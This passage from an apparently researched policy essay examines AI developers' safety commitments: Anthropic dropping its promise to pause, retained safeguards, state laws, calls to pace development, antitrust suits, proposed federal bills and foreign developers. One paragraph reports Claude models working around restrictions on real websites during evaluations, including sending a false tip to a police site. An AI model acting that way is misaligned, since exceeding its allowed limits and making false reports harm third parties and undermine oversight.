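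In the selection model, f is the penalty for dropping a safeguard, and here that penalty was embarrassment. It was enough to get work on safeguards done, but not to make Anthropic accept a pause that might last years. Karnofsky thinks the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse for weapons without the policy, because making the goal public got busy teams to cooperate. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest withdrawal to a promise the company would not keep. They still expect the change to make the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely, and they worry that other developers will weaken their own policies without adding comparable reports.

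### Safeguards that developers kept

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which might have cost it money later, but kept safeguards it was already paying for. It had adopted the ASL-3 safeguards unilaterally and, by its own account, at reasonable cost, and version 3.0 of its policy did not lower them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. Competition has therefore not removed every safeguard that costs money.

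In October 2026 Anthropic again acted without waiting for its rivals, suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction. According to Fortune, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic suspended access even though it called the impact of these actions minimal. Tests without the internet are less realistic, so the company learns less about its own products from them.

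Anthropic's suspension is evidence against the strongest form of the argument, but its cost was modest. Anthropic kept training and selling models, and it acted after embarrassing incidents that could have led to lawsuits or new rules. The suspension is more like the Texas generators' repairs after the 2021 storm than a pause of unknown length.

The law now requires some of what developers once did voluntarily. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, together with its code of practice, impose related duties. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's new risk reports broadly resemble those that California and the EU expect, so Anthropic would probably have made some of version 3.0's additions anyway.

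None of these laws restored the promise to pause. A developer in California can change its framework if it publishes its reasons, and Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, which left it free to rewrite the voluntary one. Karnofsky has found that lawmakers much prefer to require things that companies already do. Mowshowitz uses this point against him, arguing that a company that stops promising to pause makes a law requiring pauses less likely.

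### The move towards common rules

The early supporters of these policies did not expect them to be enough. One of them wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary adoption was no substitute for regulation. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy takes the same position, but Williams and Freund complained that the company was not pushing for strong rules as hard as its own reasoning required.

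In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. It also proposed that developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

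Suppose a developer is 60 days ahead of its closest rival. It would fall 30 days behind if it alone waited 90 days, but would keep its lead if both waited. A law requiring both to wait could therefore get Anthropic to accept a delay that it would not promise on its own.

According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. The charge has some merit, because tests and inspectors cost a large company less per customer than a small one, and Anthropic would be helping to write rules for its competitors. But the waiting period would fall mainly on the developers with the strongest models, so it would be a poor way for them to keep others out. Whether the charge holds depends largely on whether a law exempts small developers, as Anthropic recommends for its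 own proposed standards.

Companies that try to slow down together without a law can face antitrust suits. The Associated Press reports that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reports that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

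The suit may fail, because American courts generally protect companies that lobby together for a law. It could still discourage the private agreements that companies might rely on until Congress acts. States similarly outlawed the fire insurers' boards, which had kept up reserves and inspections by fixing prices. Customers have good reason to distrust rivals who agree to offer less, even when the motive is safety.

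*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals that were before Congress on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but it would do less about models that a company uses only internally.

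The SAFE AI Act comes closest to replacing Anthropic's original promise to pause, which the company withdrew 29 months after publishing it. The act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, put government evaluators inside the companies, and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It is only a discussion draft, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

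### Developers in other countries

A government can set conditions for selling in its market. The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply to any developer that offers one there, wherever the developer is based, much as foreign banks had to satisfy supervisors in New York and London. Such conditions work less well for enforcing a pause. An American regulator could keep a Chinese model off the American market, but it could not stop the developer from training a stronger one in China. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, people can download and run it almost anywhere.

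Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom, and in their letter the employees ask for an international effort for much the same reason. The Basel bank rules suggest that a few large powers could start such an effort, but also that a minimum standard is easier to preserve than later additions to it.

An American law would still bind the rivals that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each fear most, because those three companies make the strongest public models. The best Chinese models with published weights are some months behind, so American developers could wait 60 to 90 days without losing their lead. But if the lead were five months and every wait reduced it by the full 90 days, two waits would use it up, unless Chinese developers also slowed down because they had less to copy.
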